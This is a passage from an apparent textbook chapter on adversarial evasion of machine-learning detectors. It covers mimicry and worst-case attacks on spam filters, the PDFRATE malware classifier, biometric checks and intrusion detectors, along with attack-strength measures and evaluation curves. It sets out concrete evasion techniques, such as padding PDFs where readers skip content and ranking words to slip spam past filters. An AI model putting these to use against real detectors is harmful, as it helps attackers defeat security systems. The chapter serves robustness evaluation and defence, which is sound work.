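| Words with the highest ratio of frequency in ordinary English to frequency in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

Adding random words made an email look more like spam, probably because spammers had used them so much that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Adding words that are frequent in legitimate email helped a little, but many of them are just as frequent in spam. Choosing words by the ratio of their frequency in legitimate email to their frequency in spam worked much better. This requires a sample of spam, which is easy to collect.

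The ranges reflect the choice of legitimate examples. Lowd and Meek assumed that a spammer would have trouble getting other people's email, so they instead used Reuters news articles from 1987, samples of written and spoken British English, and posts to the Usenet discussion network from 1992. The Reuters articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against logistic regression, and the Usenet posts gave the reverse. A spammer without feedback from the filter could not have known which to choose. With test queries to the filter, about 30 words were enough against either classifier.

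The ratio attack suits naive Bayes because the filter computes its weights in nearly the same way. Its weight for the presence of a word is

log [ p(word | spam) / p(word | legitimate) ]

An attacker with the filter's training data and settings could compute its weights exactly. A mimicry attacker comes closer to the worst-case adversary as its examples improve. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to separate the two classes, so word frequencies are a poorer guide to those weights.

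### Copying, matching and merging

"Mimicry" covers several procedures that can produce different items. The simplest is to copy one legitimate example. The attacker sets every feature they can change to the example's value. If they can change every feature, the resulting item has the same feature values as the legitimate example.

An attacker can also match the feature frequencies of the whole legitimate class, as Fogla and colleagues did with bytes. Each value is then common among legitimate items, but the combination may not occur in any of them. *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage* (2026) uses a crude version for numerical features. It takes the features that most influence a trained intrusion detector and moves any value in malicious traffic that falls outside the 5th to 95th percentile of legitimate traffic to the edge of that range. Choosing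 features by their influence requires some knowledge of the classifier, so the attack is not pure imitation.

Merging joins malicious and legitimate content in one item, for example by hiding malicious code inside a working game. If features record only whether something is present, the merged item has every feature of both parts. The suspicious features remain, so success depends on whether the legitimate part lowers the score enough. In the earlier toy filter, the spam containing "prize", "free" and "click" scores 3.0. Pasting it into a legitimate email that contains "regards" and "meeting" lowers the score to 2.2, and the filter still blocks it. Using an email that contains "invoice" and "thesis" instead would lower the score to −0.5 and get the spam through.

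Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) note in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that researchers usually assume attackers will merge a malicious app with a legitimate one. The paper proposes a more sophisticated imitation based on frequencies.

### The frequency-difference rule

Demontis and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the features and has a sample of malicious and legitimate items. For each yes/no feature k, the attacker computes

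ŵₖ = p(xₖ = 1 | malicious) − p(xₖ = 1 | legitimate)

and uses the result in place of the classifier's weight. The attacker then makes the same kind of changes as the worst-case adversary, in order of the size of ŵₖ: adding absent features with a negative difference and removing present ones with a positive difference. Only the ranking differs.

The toy filter shows what the attacker loses by not knowing the real weights. The frequencies below are hypothetical:

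| Change | In spam | In legitimate email | Difference | Filter's weight | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 3.0 |
| Insert "regards" | 5% | 65% | −0.60 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Insert "meeting" | 10% | 55% | −0.45 | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| Remove "free" | 50% | 10% | +0.40 | +1.5 | 0.7 |
| Remove "click" | 45% | 10% | +0.35 | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| Remove "prize" | 30% | 2% | +0.28 | +2.0 | −1.8 |
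| Insert "invoice" | 20% less 15 points = 5% | 20% | −0.15 | −1.0 | −2.8 |
| Insert "thesis" | 0.1% | 5.1% | −0.05 | −2.5 | −5.3 |

The mimicry adversary needs five changes to get the spam through, whereas the worst-case adversary needed two. Its worst mistake is ranking "thesis" low. The filter gives that word the heaviest weight because it almost never occurs in spam, but it is also rare in legitimate email. The difference between a word's two frequencies can't exceed the higher one, so the adversary's rule ranks rare words low, however well they separate spam from legitimate email. Ranking words by Lowd and Meek's ratio would put "thesis" first, and a spammer who only added words would then need three: "thesis", "regards" and "meeting".

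After seven changes, the email contains all four words that suggest legitimate mail and none that suggest spam. If the words occur independently, only about one legitimate email in 270 contains all four, and the average one contains fewer than two. Inserting a word brings an email closer to the average legitimate one only if more than half of legitimate emails contain it, which is true of "regards" and "meeting" but not of "invoice" or "thesis". The last two changes therefore make the spam less like the average legitimate email, although they lower its score a good deal.

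This happens because the rule minimises the sum of ŵₖxₖ, which falls both as an item gets closer to the legitimate average and as it gets farther from the malicious average. The rule is in effect a worst-case attack on a simple surrogate classifier that assigns each item to the class with the nearer average. With a small allowance, it produces a fair imitation of legitimate items, but with a large one it exaggerates the features that distinguish them from malicious items. A linear filter will pass the exaggerated version, but a detector of unusual combinations might catch it. An attacker who wanted to match the legitimate frequencies would put "regards" in about 65% of the emails instead of all of them.

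### A test on a deployed PDF detector

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested imitation on PDFRATE, an online service they did not control. It scored PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". PDFRATE's developers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features, which include the number of pages and fonts and the length of the author's name.

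Šrndić and Laskov found a way to change 68 of PDFRATE's features without touching the malicious part of a file. PDF readers jump from the end of a file to an index of its contents and skip anything between the two, but PDFRATE scanned every byte, so text planted in that gap could add to its counts. An attacker could set 35 of the features freely but could only increase the other 33.

They started with 100 malicious files from PDFRATE's own training data, which made evasion harder because the classifier had already learned their labels. All but three scored 100%. For each file, they chose 30 legitimate files at random and made 30 versions, each copying the modifiable features of one legitimate file. They scored the versions with a classifier trained on the attacker's own computer and submitted only the best to PDFRATE. Choosing the best version goes beyond imitation, because it uses an estimate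 of g.

The mimicry attack cut the median score to about 42% when the attacker knew only the features, to 37% when the attacker also knew the type of classifier, and to 28% when the attacker had the training data as well. For an attacker who knew only the features, a gradient attack on a surrogate worked better than mimicry, cutting the median to about a third. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowing the features gives an attacker most of the advantage. A separate analysis tool confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

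PDFRATE's developers had not published a threshold, so the median scores cannot be converted directly into a detection rate. At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have evaded detection in every version of the attack except imitation with knowledge of the features alone. When the attacker knew the classifier type but lacked the training data, the attacker's local copy underestimated PDFRATE's scores. Its median for the altered files was 18%, half of PDFRATE's. With the right training data, the two medians were almost identical.

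The study also tested a defence that PDFRATE's developers had proposed against attackers who give the most important features random values typical of legitimate files. The developers "vaccinated" the classifier by altering some of its malicious training examples in the same way. This worked well against that attack, but the vaccinated classifier's detection accuracy fell below 10% against the mimicry attack. Training on examples of the mimicry attack restored accuracy, so the defender has to anticipate correctly how attackers will imitate legitimate files.

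### Copying one trait in a biometric system

Designers commonly believe that an identity check is safer when it combines a face score with a fingerprint score than when it uses either alone, because an impostor would have to forge both traits. Biggio and colleagues also tested this belief in their simulated attack, described earlier.

The data came from 517 people, with one genuine pair of scores for each and 266,772 impostor pairs. The system compares how likely a pair of scores is for genuine users with how likely it is for impostors, and accepts the person if the ratio is high enough. It treats the two scores as independent, so the ratio is a product:

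[ p(face | genuine) / p(face | impostor) ] × [ p(fingerprint | genuine) / p(fingerprint | impostor) ]

A very high value in one bracket can outweigh a low value in the other. In this simulation, the system accepted about 70% of impostors with a copied fingerprint and 10% of those with a copied face, so also checking the face did little to stop an impostor who could forge a fingerprint. The gap suggests that the fingerprint score separated genuine users from impostors much better, and that the system therefore gave it more weight.

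### Recent tests on intrusion detectors

Many current intrusion detectors analyze a provenance graph, which records which programs, files and network connections acted on which others. An intruder can imitate normal activity by adding harmless events around the malicious ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of how host-based detectors reason about time, cites a study in which mimicry evaded every provenance detector tested without changing what the intrusion achieved.

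Developers of newer detectors report much better results, often against one published attack by Goyal and others:

- *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) presents SHIELD, which uses a large language model to analyse suspicious activity. The test added up to 4,000 fake events to a data set with only 161 malicious entities to attach them to. SHIELD's correct detections fell from 15 to 14 and its false alarms rose from none to three.
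- *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection under the same attack, which had defeated several earlier systems. ProvAgent learns what each kind of program normally does, so harmless activity by the wrong program adds to the suspicion.
- *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that its detector, ProvFusion, missed nothing under the attack but raised slightly more false alarms. The likely reason is that the planted events were themselves unusual for the programs involved.

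These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Goyal and others designed their attack for detectors that compare whole sections of the graph, and *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* acknowledges that the attack is not directly suited to testing a detector that judges individual programs and events. An intruder who knew the new features would imitate those instead, by choosing events that are normal for each program. The vaccinated PDFRATE also looked strong until it was tested against a different form of imitation.

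### A limit on every detector

Close imitation limits what any detector can achieve with a given set of features. Let P be the distribution of altered malicious feature vectors and Q the distribution of legitimate ones. A detector flags some set A of feature vectors, so its detection rate is P(A) and its false positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set:

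TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A

It follows at once that

detection rate − false positive rate = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The bound holds for any discriminant function and any threshold. It also holds for a detector that decides partly at random, because such a detector's rates are averages of the rates of deterministic detectors.

For a numerical case, suppose a filter checks only for "regards" and "free":

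| The email contains | Legitimate email | Altered spam |
|---|---|---|
| "regards" only | 60% | 50% |
| Neither word | 30% | 25% |
| Both words | 5% | 10% |
| "free" only | 5% | 15% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences: (10 + 5 + 5 + 10) / 2 = 15 percentage points, or 0.15. A filter that flags every email containing "free" reaches the limit, with a detection rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 10%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the bound on the detection rate is 16%, but a filter using these two features can detect at most 3% of the altered spam. The best evidence of spam is "free" without "regards", which is three times as common in altered spam as in legitimate email. Flagging a random fifth of those emails catches 3% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate email.

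The bound applies even to a defender who knows exactly how the attacker alters items and retrains the classifier accordingly. A worst-case attack is computed against one particular g, and retraining may defeat it. If the altered items have the same distribution as legitimate ones, retraining cannot help, the detection rate equals the false positive rate, and the defender needs new features. *IDSMorph* (2026), for example, describes a network intrusion detector that examines which services a machine contacts as well as the traffic itself. The detector's performance fell by less than 2 points when intruders imitated normal packets, and by less than 3 when they also imitated observed patterns of use. The paper acknowledges that an intruder who imitated all the observed service accesses could remove the evidence the detector relies on.

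An attacker could in principle reach a distance of zero by exactly copying a new, randomly chosen legitimate example each time. Fogla and colleagues similarly noted that a packet that exactly matches a normal one should pass unless the normal packet would itself have caused a false alarm. Reusing the same example is riskier because, although it may fool a detector trained before the attack, the altered items are all alike, so the distance is large and the defender can block that one combination.

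Real attacks usually can't imitate legitimate examples exactly because the attacker can't control some features. In the biometric simulation, the system wrongly rejected 10% of genuine users and caught about 30% of impostors with a copied fingerprint, so the distance between the impostor and genuine distributions was at least 0.20. It caught 90% of impostors with a copied face, so that distance was at least 0.80. In both cases, the system could still use the score the impostor hadn't copied to detect some attacks. An exact copy of both scores from the same genuine user would have reduced the distance to zero, and the system would have accepted 90% of such impostors.

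An attack's malicious function can also leave traces that no legitimate item has, like the three system calls that Wagner and Soto had to drop from their attack. An attacker who matches features one at a time can miss how they occur together, and the attacker's examples may differ from the legitimate items the classifier sees. An imperfect imitation may still succeed, because its distance from legitimate items only limits the best possible detector, and a deployed one may be far worse. Šrndić and Laskov could alter only a third of PDFRATE's features, but that was enough to mislead most of its decision trees.

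## Attack strength: how much change is allowed

Attack strength is the most an adversary may change each malicious item. At a strength of zero, the test measures ordinary performance, and raising the strength shows how quickly the classifier fails.

The attacker's knowledge is separate from the attack's strength. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of research on attacks against machine learning, recommends varying both. The 2010 spam experiments did so by setting the same limits for three attackers who knew different amounts about the filter's weights.

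Attack strength also excludes the number of queries the attacker makes. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who sends test emails to a filter to learn how it works. They measured the attack by how far the final email differed from the one the spammer wanted to send, and counted the queries separately. If a spammer needs thousands of queries to find a single word change that gets the email past the filter, the attack still has strength 1.

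Nor does strength include the share of malicious items that the adversary alters. If that share is s, and D(n) is the detection rate for items altered at strength n, the overall detection rate is

(1 − s) × D(0) + s × D(n)

For example, a filter that catches 99% of unaltered spam and 20% of altered spam catches 59.5% overall if half the spam is altered. Most evasion tests set s to 1, so their results describe only the altered items. In poisoning tests, "strength" usually means the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The 2013 gradient attack includes a term that draws items towards known legitimate files. The weight of this term affects where the attack moves an item but not how far the item may go, so it does not measure attack strength.

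### Units of change

Four units of attack strength are common. The table applies them to two ways of adding ten keywords to a PDF file, where each feature counts how often one keyword occurs.

| Unit | What it measures | One keyword added ten times | Ten keywords added once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance (L0) | Number of features that differ | 1 | 10 |
| Manhattan distance (L1) | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 10 | 10 |
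| Euclidean distance (L2) | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 10 | 3.2 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | Size of the biggest change to any feature | 10 | 1 |

In the 2013 PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues measured changes with the Manhattan distance, which equals the number of keywords the attacker adds. The Hamming distance would have been a poor choice because even a limit of one changed feature would have let the attacker add the same keyword up to 100 times, the highest count a feature could record.

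Some researchers recommend measuring changes with a distance that reflects the attacker's effort or cost. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) add that the Manhattan distance suits an attacker who finds it easier to change a few features a lot, and the Euclidean distance suits one who finds it easier to change many features slightly. A limit on the largest single change suits an attacker who can change every feature slightly without extra effort, for example by adjusting the brightness of every pixel in an image.

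With yes/no features, the choice of distance is simpler. The Manhattan and Hamming distances are equal, and the Euclidean distance is their square root, so nine flips give a Euclidean distance of 3. A limit on the largest single change is useless because it either forbids every flip or permits them all.

The same number can allow very different amounts of damage in different units. If the features of a linear classifier could take any value, an attacker with a limit of d could lower the score by at most

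- d × max |wᵢ| under the Manhattan distance, by putting the whole change into the feature with the heaviest weight;
- d × √(Σ wᵢ²) under the Euclidean distance, by changing each feature in proportion to its weight;
- d × Σ |wᵢ| under a limit on the largest single change, by moving every feature as far as possible.

With the toy filter's seven weights, a limit of 1 would lower the score by 2.5, 3.75 or 8.3, depending on the unit used to measure the change, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its unit.

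### When some changes cost more than others

Counting changed words treats every word as equally easy to change, but a spammer can drop "click" more easily than the link to the shop. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) therefore gives each feature its own price cᵢ and measures an attack by its total cost:

Σ cᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also allows a weight of zero on changes to features the attacker does not care about, and an infinite weight on changes to features that must stay as they are. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives increases and decreases in a feature separate weights, each at one of four levels from negligible to high. If its threat model lets a low-weight feature move twice as far as a medium-weight one, each unit of change in the low-weight feature counts half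 as much.

When some flips use up more of the attacker's limit than others, the greedy rule from the worst-case attack is no longer exact. The attacker must choose the set of flips that lowers the score most without exceeding the limit. This is the 0-1 knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity, where each item is either taken whole or left.

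Suppose the toy filter's spammer has a cost limit of 9 and faces these hypothetical prices:

| Change | Fall in score | Cost | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "thesis" | 2.5 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Remove "prize" | 2.0 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Remove "free" | 1.5 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Insert "invoice" | 1.0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Remove "click" | 0.5 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Insert "meeting" | 0.5 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Insert "regards" | 0.3 | 4 | 0.08 |

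The greedy rule inserts "thesis" first. This leaves 3 units, too few for any other change, so the score stops at 0.5 and the filter blocks the email. Ranking the changes by how much each lowers the score per unit gives the same result. The best choice is to remove "prize" and "free", which uses exactly 9 units and lowers the score to −0.5. An evaluator who relied on either greedy rule would wrongly conclude that the filter withstands attacks of this strength.

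Ranking features by the fall in score per unit of cost works when features can take any value. Lowd and Meek point out that the attacker can then make the whole change in the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The ranking fails for yes/no features because the attacker can flip each one only once and cannot flip it partway.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) solved the reverse problem of finding the changes that get an email past a naive Bayes filter with the least total effort. They showed that this problem is NP-hard but that dynamic programming can solve it to any desired precision. The method rounds each feature's effect on the score to a whole number of small steps. It then finds the least effort needed to achieve each total fall in the score using only the first feature, then the first two, and so on. Smaller steps give a more precise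 answer but take longer.

An evaluator who fixes the total cost instead can build a similar table. Let M(i, c) be the largest fall in score that the first i flips can achieve at a cost of at most c. Then

M(i, c) = max { M(i − 1, c), M(i − 1, c − cᵢ) + |wᵢ| }

The first option leaves out flip i, and the second includes it, which is possible only if c is at least cᵢ. The answer is exact when every cᵢ is a whole number. With 20,000 words and a limit of 50 units, the table has about a million entries, which a computer can fill quickly.

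The evaluator can also quickly compute an upper bound on the fall in score. To do this, the evaluator ranks the flips by their fall per unit of cost, makes them in that order, and assumes that the attacker can make part of the first one that does not fit within the cost limit. In the example, "thesis" gives a fall of 2.5, and the remaining 3 units cover three-fifths of removing "prize", which adds 1.2. The true fall can be no greater than 3.7, so the score cannot go below −0.7. If this lower bound on the score had been zero or above, the evaluator would have known that the email could not get through, without solving the knapsack problem.

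### Two scales for mimicry

A mimicry attack can use the same limit as the worst-case attack, n_max changed features. Alternatively, the evaluator can pick a legitimate item z for the attacker to copy and measure how far the malicious item x moves towards it:

x′ = x + t(z − x), with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the item is unchanged, and at t = 1 it is a copy of the legitimate one. This scale suits measurements that vary continuously. For example, the simulated attack on the identity check uses t = 1 for the copied score. Intermediate values could represent imperfect fake fingerprints, and testing them would show how good a fake has to be to pass the check.

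The fraction t can't be used to compare mimicry with the worst case, because the worst-case adversary has no target to move towards. The same t also means different amounts of change for different items. At t = 0.5, an attacker changes 2 words in an email that differs from its legitimate target by 4 words, but 20 words in one that differs by 40.

Yes/no features create a further difficulty, since an email cannot contain 40% of a word. The fraction must then mean the share of differing words that the attacker changes to match the legitimate email, and the result depends on which words the attacker chooses. The toy spam differs in five words from a legitimate email that contains only "regards" and "meeting". Inserting those two words takes the attacker 40% of the way and lowers the score to 2.2, but the filter still blocks the email. Removing "prize" and "free" instead takes the attacker equally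 far, but lowers the score to −0.5 and gets the email through.

An evaluator comparing the two attacks should therefore set the same n_max or d_max for both. With a limit of d_max, a mimicry attack that moves in a straight line towards a target stops at t = d_max / d(x, z), or at the target if that is closer than d_max.

With the same limit for both attacks, the toy example gives these scores:

| Changes allowed (n_max) | Worst-case score | Mimicry score | Which attack gets through |
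|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | Neither |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2.2 | Worst-case only |
| 3 | −3.0 | 0.7 | Worst-case only |
| 4 | −4.0 | 0.2 | Worst-case only |
| 5 | −4.5 | −1.8 | Both |
| 6 | −5.0 | −2.8 | Both |
| 7 | −5.3 | −5.3 | Both |

The mimicry attack here uses the frequency rule. The two columns show the same score in the first row because neither adversary has changed anything, and in the last row because both have made all seven useful changes. In between, the adversary who knows the weights lowers the score by up to 4.2 points more.

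A test at only one strength could easily miss the advantage the spammer gains from knowing the filter. The filter would seem to withstand both attacks at a limit of one change, and to fail equally against both at a limit of five or more. The advantage shows only at limits of two, three and four.

### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against attack strength. To build one, the evaluator runs the simulated attack at a range of strengths, starting at zero, and each run alters the original malicious items. The classifier's threshold stays fixed at the value that gives the chosen false positive rate.

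*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) follows this procedure with a worst-case adversary and a false positive rate of 1%. An evaluator can also plot AUC₁₀%, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The left end of the curve shows performance without an attack. A curve that falls slowly indicates a more robust classifier than one that drops at once, even if both eventually reach zero. If two curves cross, neither classifier is more robust overall, and the choice between them depends on how much change the designer expects attackers to make.

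An exact worst-case curve never rises, because a higher limit still permits every change that a lower one does. If an estimated worst-case curve rises, the search failed to find the best attack for at least one limit. A mimicry curve can rise even without such an error, because the attacker may insert a word that is common in legitimate email but has a positive weight in the filter.

Measuring a classifier's performance needs as much care as measuring attack strength. Bhusal and Rastogi (2022), in *Adversarial Patterns*, trained a linear SVM on Drebin, a collection of Android apps, and let an attacker add features to the apps. Adding 12 features halved the classifier's accuracy, which was 95% without an attack. But they report using 12,000 legitimate apps and only 550 malicious ones. With that mix, a classifier that labelled every app legitimate would be right 96% of the time, so altering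 the malicious apps alone could not halve its accuracy. Their curve must describe a different mix of apps, or an attack that also altered legitimate ones. A detection rate at a fixed false positive rate avoids this ambiguity because it does not depend on the mix.

### The 2014 spam experiment

The comparison of eight spam filters described earlier shows how a designer can use these curves. Biggio and colleagues chose each filter's vocabulary by information gain, a measure of how well a word's presence indicates whether an email is spam. They then applied the greedy rule to the feature vectors, without rewriting any emails, and plotted AUC₁₀% as n_max increased.

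The eight curves started at almost the same height but fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead at every attack strength, so the designer could choose it without guessing how many words a real spammer would change and without losing accuracy on unaltered email.

Every curve reached zero at 30 to 50 changed words, even though AUC₁₀% includes thresholds low enough to block a tenth of legitimate email. Most operators would set a higher threshold, and the filter would then catch nothing after as many changes or fewer.

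The greedy rule is exact for these filters, so the curves show the true worst case for the permitted changes. The experiment used one collection and one training/test split, so it does not show how much the curves would vary with different samples. The large differences in decline are probably real, but small gaps between curves could be due to chance.

### How many changes each item needs

An evaluator can also draw a worst-case curve by finding k, the smallest number of changes each malicious item needs to evade the classifier at a fixed threshold. The toy spam has k = 2. The detection rate at strength n is the share of malicious items with k greater than n.

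Zhang and colleagues use the average of k over all malicious items, which earlier work had called the "hardness of evasion", to summarise a classifier's robustness. This average is closely related to the area under the curve. The filter catches an item that needs k changes at strengths 0, 1, …, k − 1, which is k strengths in all. Adding up the detection rates at every strength therefore gives the average of k:

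average k = D(0) + D(1) + D(2) + …

The average is infinite if some items can never evade, so in practice the evaluator must stop at some strength. Zhang and colleagues averaged the detection rate over limits from 0 to 20 words when they tuned a method for selecting features that make a filter harder to evade. They looked for the setting with the highest average among those that lost at most 1% in detection without an attack. The resulting filters detected significantly more altered spam than filters with conventionally selected features, and about as much unaltered spam.

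A single average makes it easy to rank classifiers, but it can hide important differences. Suppose that every spam email needs 10 changes to get past one filter, while half need 1 change and half need 19 to get past another. Both filters average 10. At a limit of 5 changes, the first catches all the spam and the second only half, so a designer who expects light editing should choose the first. A designer who expects spammers to make about 15 changes should choose the second, because it still catches half the spam at that limit and the first catches none. The average also weights every attack strength in the range equally, although attackers may rarely use some of them.

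### Choosing the largest strength to test

If the range is too short, the test may end before the classifiers begin to differ. If it is too long, the averages will include attacks that no one would make. The attacker's interests suggest one way to set the limit. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the adversary leaves an item alone if the cost of changing it is higher than the benefit of getting through. For example, a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

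They also give a quick test for ruling out an attack. In the earlier example with unequal prices, one unit of cost lowers the score by at most 0.42, so lowering it from 3.0 to zero must cost at least 7.2. If getting this email through is worth only 7 units to the spammer, the evaluator can conclude that the spammer won't alter it. The cheapest successful attack actually costs 9. However, the evaluator has to estimate the attacker's costs and benefits, which Dalvi and colleagues assume both sides know.

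Legitimate items also limit how strong a useful test attack can be. If a spam email differs from a legitimate one in only five features, an attacker allowed five changes can give the spam the same feature vector as the legitimate email. No filter that uses those features can then pass the legitimate email and block the altered spam, so failure at that strength is weak evidence about the learning method.

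Some tests at a very high strength are still useful for checking the attack itself. If the attacker can make any change, the detection rate should fall to zero, as long as the classifier labels at least one possible item legitimate. If the curve levels off above zero, the search is probably getting stuck, as it did on the neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiments. But if the attacker can only add content, the curve may level off because some items cannot evade detection. An evaluator can use the full range of strengths to check the attack and a shorter, realistic range to choose between classifiers.

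### Why equal numbers can mean different things

The number given for an attack's strength depends on how the features are scaled. Zhang and colleagues divided every keyword count by 100 and tested PDF detectors at strengths from 0 to 0.5, which is equivalent to the range of 0 to 50 used in the 2013 paper.

Even without rescaling, a change to one feature may take more effort than a change to another. The linear SVM in the 2013 PDF experiments failed after far fewer changes than the 2014 spam filters, but this does not show that PDF detectors are easier to evade. Adding a keyword to a file and changing a word in an email are different tasks, and the two studies also measured performance differently.

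Earlier studies found that using fewer features can leave ordinary accuracy intact while letting an attacker evade the classifier with fewer changes. Zhang and colleagues note that the average number of changes needed may depend on the number of features. When they weigh robustness against accuracy, they therefore divide the robustness measure by its largest value among the feature sets being compared.

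Dividing the number of changed words by the number of features can reverse a comparison between filters. In the 2014 experiment, 30 to 50 changed words are 3% to 5% of the features of a filter with 1,000 words, but only 0.15% to 0.25% of those of a filter with 20,000. Measured by percentage, the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words would look far weaker than the small filters, although a spammer had to change more words to achieve the same effect on it. The spammer edits only the message, so the number of other words in the filter's vocabulary doesn't matter to them.

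The fairest unit for comparing filters on the same emails is the number of edits the attacker makes, which can differ from the number of features that change. For example, if a filter's features are pairs of neighbouring words, inserting one word between two others can remove one pair and create two new ones. A limit of three changed features would then allow only one such insertion, but it would allow three against a filter whose features are single words.

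## Partial knowledge and combined attacks

Many attackers know more about a classifier than the mimicry adversary and less than the worst-case adversary. The two adversaries also differ in strategy, which can vary independently of knowledge. An attacker who has never seen g can try to lower it using a surrogate, and an attacker who knows g exactly can still choose mimicry. The table lists five attackers in rough order of knowledge.

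| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attacker chooses changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Whether each feature raises or lowers the score | In random order |
| Roughly guessed weights | The same, and a partly correct ranking of the weights | In the guessed order |
| Mimicry | The features and some legitimate examples | Towards the legitimate examples |
| Surrogate classifier | The features and labelled examples of both classes | To lower the surrogate's score most |
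| Perfect knowledge | The features and the trained classifier | To lower g most |

The order is only rough because experiments usually simulate the guessers by scrambling the true weights. The scrambled weights still show the guessers whether each feature raises or lowers the score, which a mimicry attacker has to infer.

### Guessing which words matter

The 2010 spam study measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the filter. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVM and logistic regression filters on the first 20,000 emails in the TREC 2007 collection and tested them on the next 20,000. The features were the 20,000 words with the highest information gain. They then ran the greedy worst-case algorithm with three rankings of the words: the true one, one altered by 10,000 swaps between randomly chosen pairs of words to represent a less informed attacker,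 and a completely shuffled one to represent a "random" attacker.

The worst-case attacker needed fewer than 20 changes per email to lower the logistic regression filter's AUC₁₀% to 0.08. The attacker with the partly shuffled list needed more than 60, and the random attacker needed more than 400.

The threefold rise from 20 to 60 is about what the swapping should cause. If the same word could take part in several swaps, a given word had a (1 − 2/20,000)^10,000, or about 37%, chance of not being swapped. Roughly a third of the places near the top of the attacker's list would then hold one of the heaviest words, and the attacker would waste the other changes on words that hardly matter.

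The random attacker still needed to know the sign of every weight, because the algorithm made only changes that lower the score. A spammer without that knowledge would often insert words that make an email look more like spam, as random dictionary words did in Lowd and Meek's test. The figure of 400 is therefore probably too low for a spammer who knows nothing about the weights.

Biggio and colleagues designed the 2010 study mainly to test ensembles, which average the scores of several classifiers. They built each ensemble either by bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the emails, or by the random subspace method, which trains each member on a random subset of the words. An average of linear scores is also linear, so the greedy algorithm still finds the true worst case. Averaging usually spread the weight more evenly over the words, which forces an attacker to change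 more of them.

Against the worst-case attack, bagging made both the logistic regression and SVM text filters more robust at every setting tested. The random subspace method slightly helped logistic regression in ensembles of 10 or 20 members, but it never helped the SVM. Against the two less informed attackers, both methods slightly helped logistic regression. Bagging also helped the SVM against both attackers, while the random subspace method helped it only against the random attacker. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered email.

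The study also compared ways of weighting 549 of SpamAssassin's tests, and the result depended on who was attacking:

| Attacker | SpamAssassin's hand-adjusted weights compared with a single learned filter |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | Much more robust |
| Partly shuffled ranking | About equally robust |
| Random | Less robust |

This is probably because the learned filters relied heavily on a few tests, which an informed attacker changes first and one choosing at random rarely picks. The hand-adjusted weights were much more even, so a random change did more damage. A designer who tested only the worst case would choose the hand-adjusted weights, and one who expected clumsy attackers might choose the learned ones.

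### An objective that combines both strategies

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues proposed an attack that lowers the score and imitates legitimate items at the same time. It looks for the altered item x′ that solves

minimise ĝ(x′) − (λ/n) Σ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

where the sum covers n legitimate examples xᵢ.

The term ĝ(x′) is the attacker's version of the score. An attacker with perfect knowledge uses g itself, and one with limited knowledge uses the score of a surrogate classifier.

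The function k measures how close x′ is to a legitimate example. It equals 1 when the two coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. Its average over the examples estimates the density of legitimate items around x′. Subtracting this estimate rewards the attacker for moving x′ into areas where legitimate items are dense, and λ sets the size of the reward.

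If λ is zero, the attacker only lowers the score, and if λ is very large, the attack becomes almost pure imitation.

Biggio and colleagues added the density term for two reasons. It helps keep gradient descent away from flat regions far from any training examples, where the search can get stuck. The surrogate is also least reliable in those regions, because it had no training data there, so an item that evades the surrogate is more likely to evade the real classifier if it is close to known legitimate examples.

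On the handwritten digits, setting λ to 10 made the altered 3 look like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, but its score fell more slowly than with λ set to 0.

### The 2013 PDF experiment

The main test used 500 malicious PDF files from a public malware collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues split the files at random five times, each time into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and set the detectors to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any.

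An attacker with limited knowledge trained a surrogate of the same type as the target on only 100 files, which the target had labelled. Using the files' true labels gave similar results, because the detectors classified almost all the files correctly.

The experiment compared λ = 0 with λ = 500. The closeness function was exp(−d/h), where d is the total difference in keyword counts and h was 10. A legitimate file that differed by 10 keywords contributed 0.37 to the sum, and one that differed by 50 contributed only 0.007. To save time, the attack used at most the 50 nearest legitimate files.

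| Detector | Score alone (λ = 0) | Score and density (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions | Missed fewer at the same limit |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | Held out longer than the linear SVM | Missed significantly more with γ = 1 and perfect knowledge |
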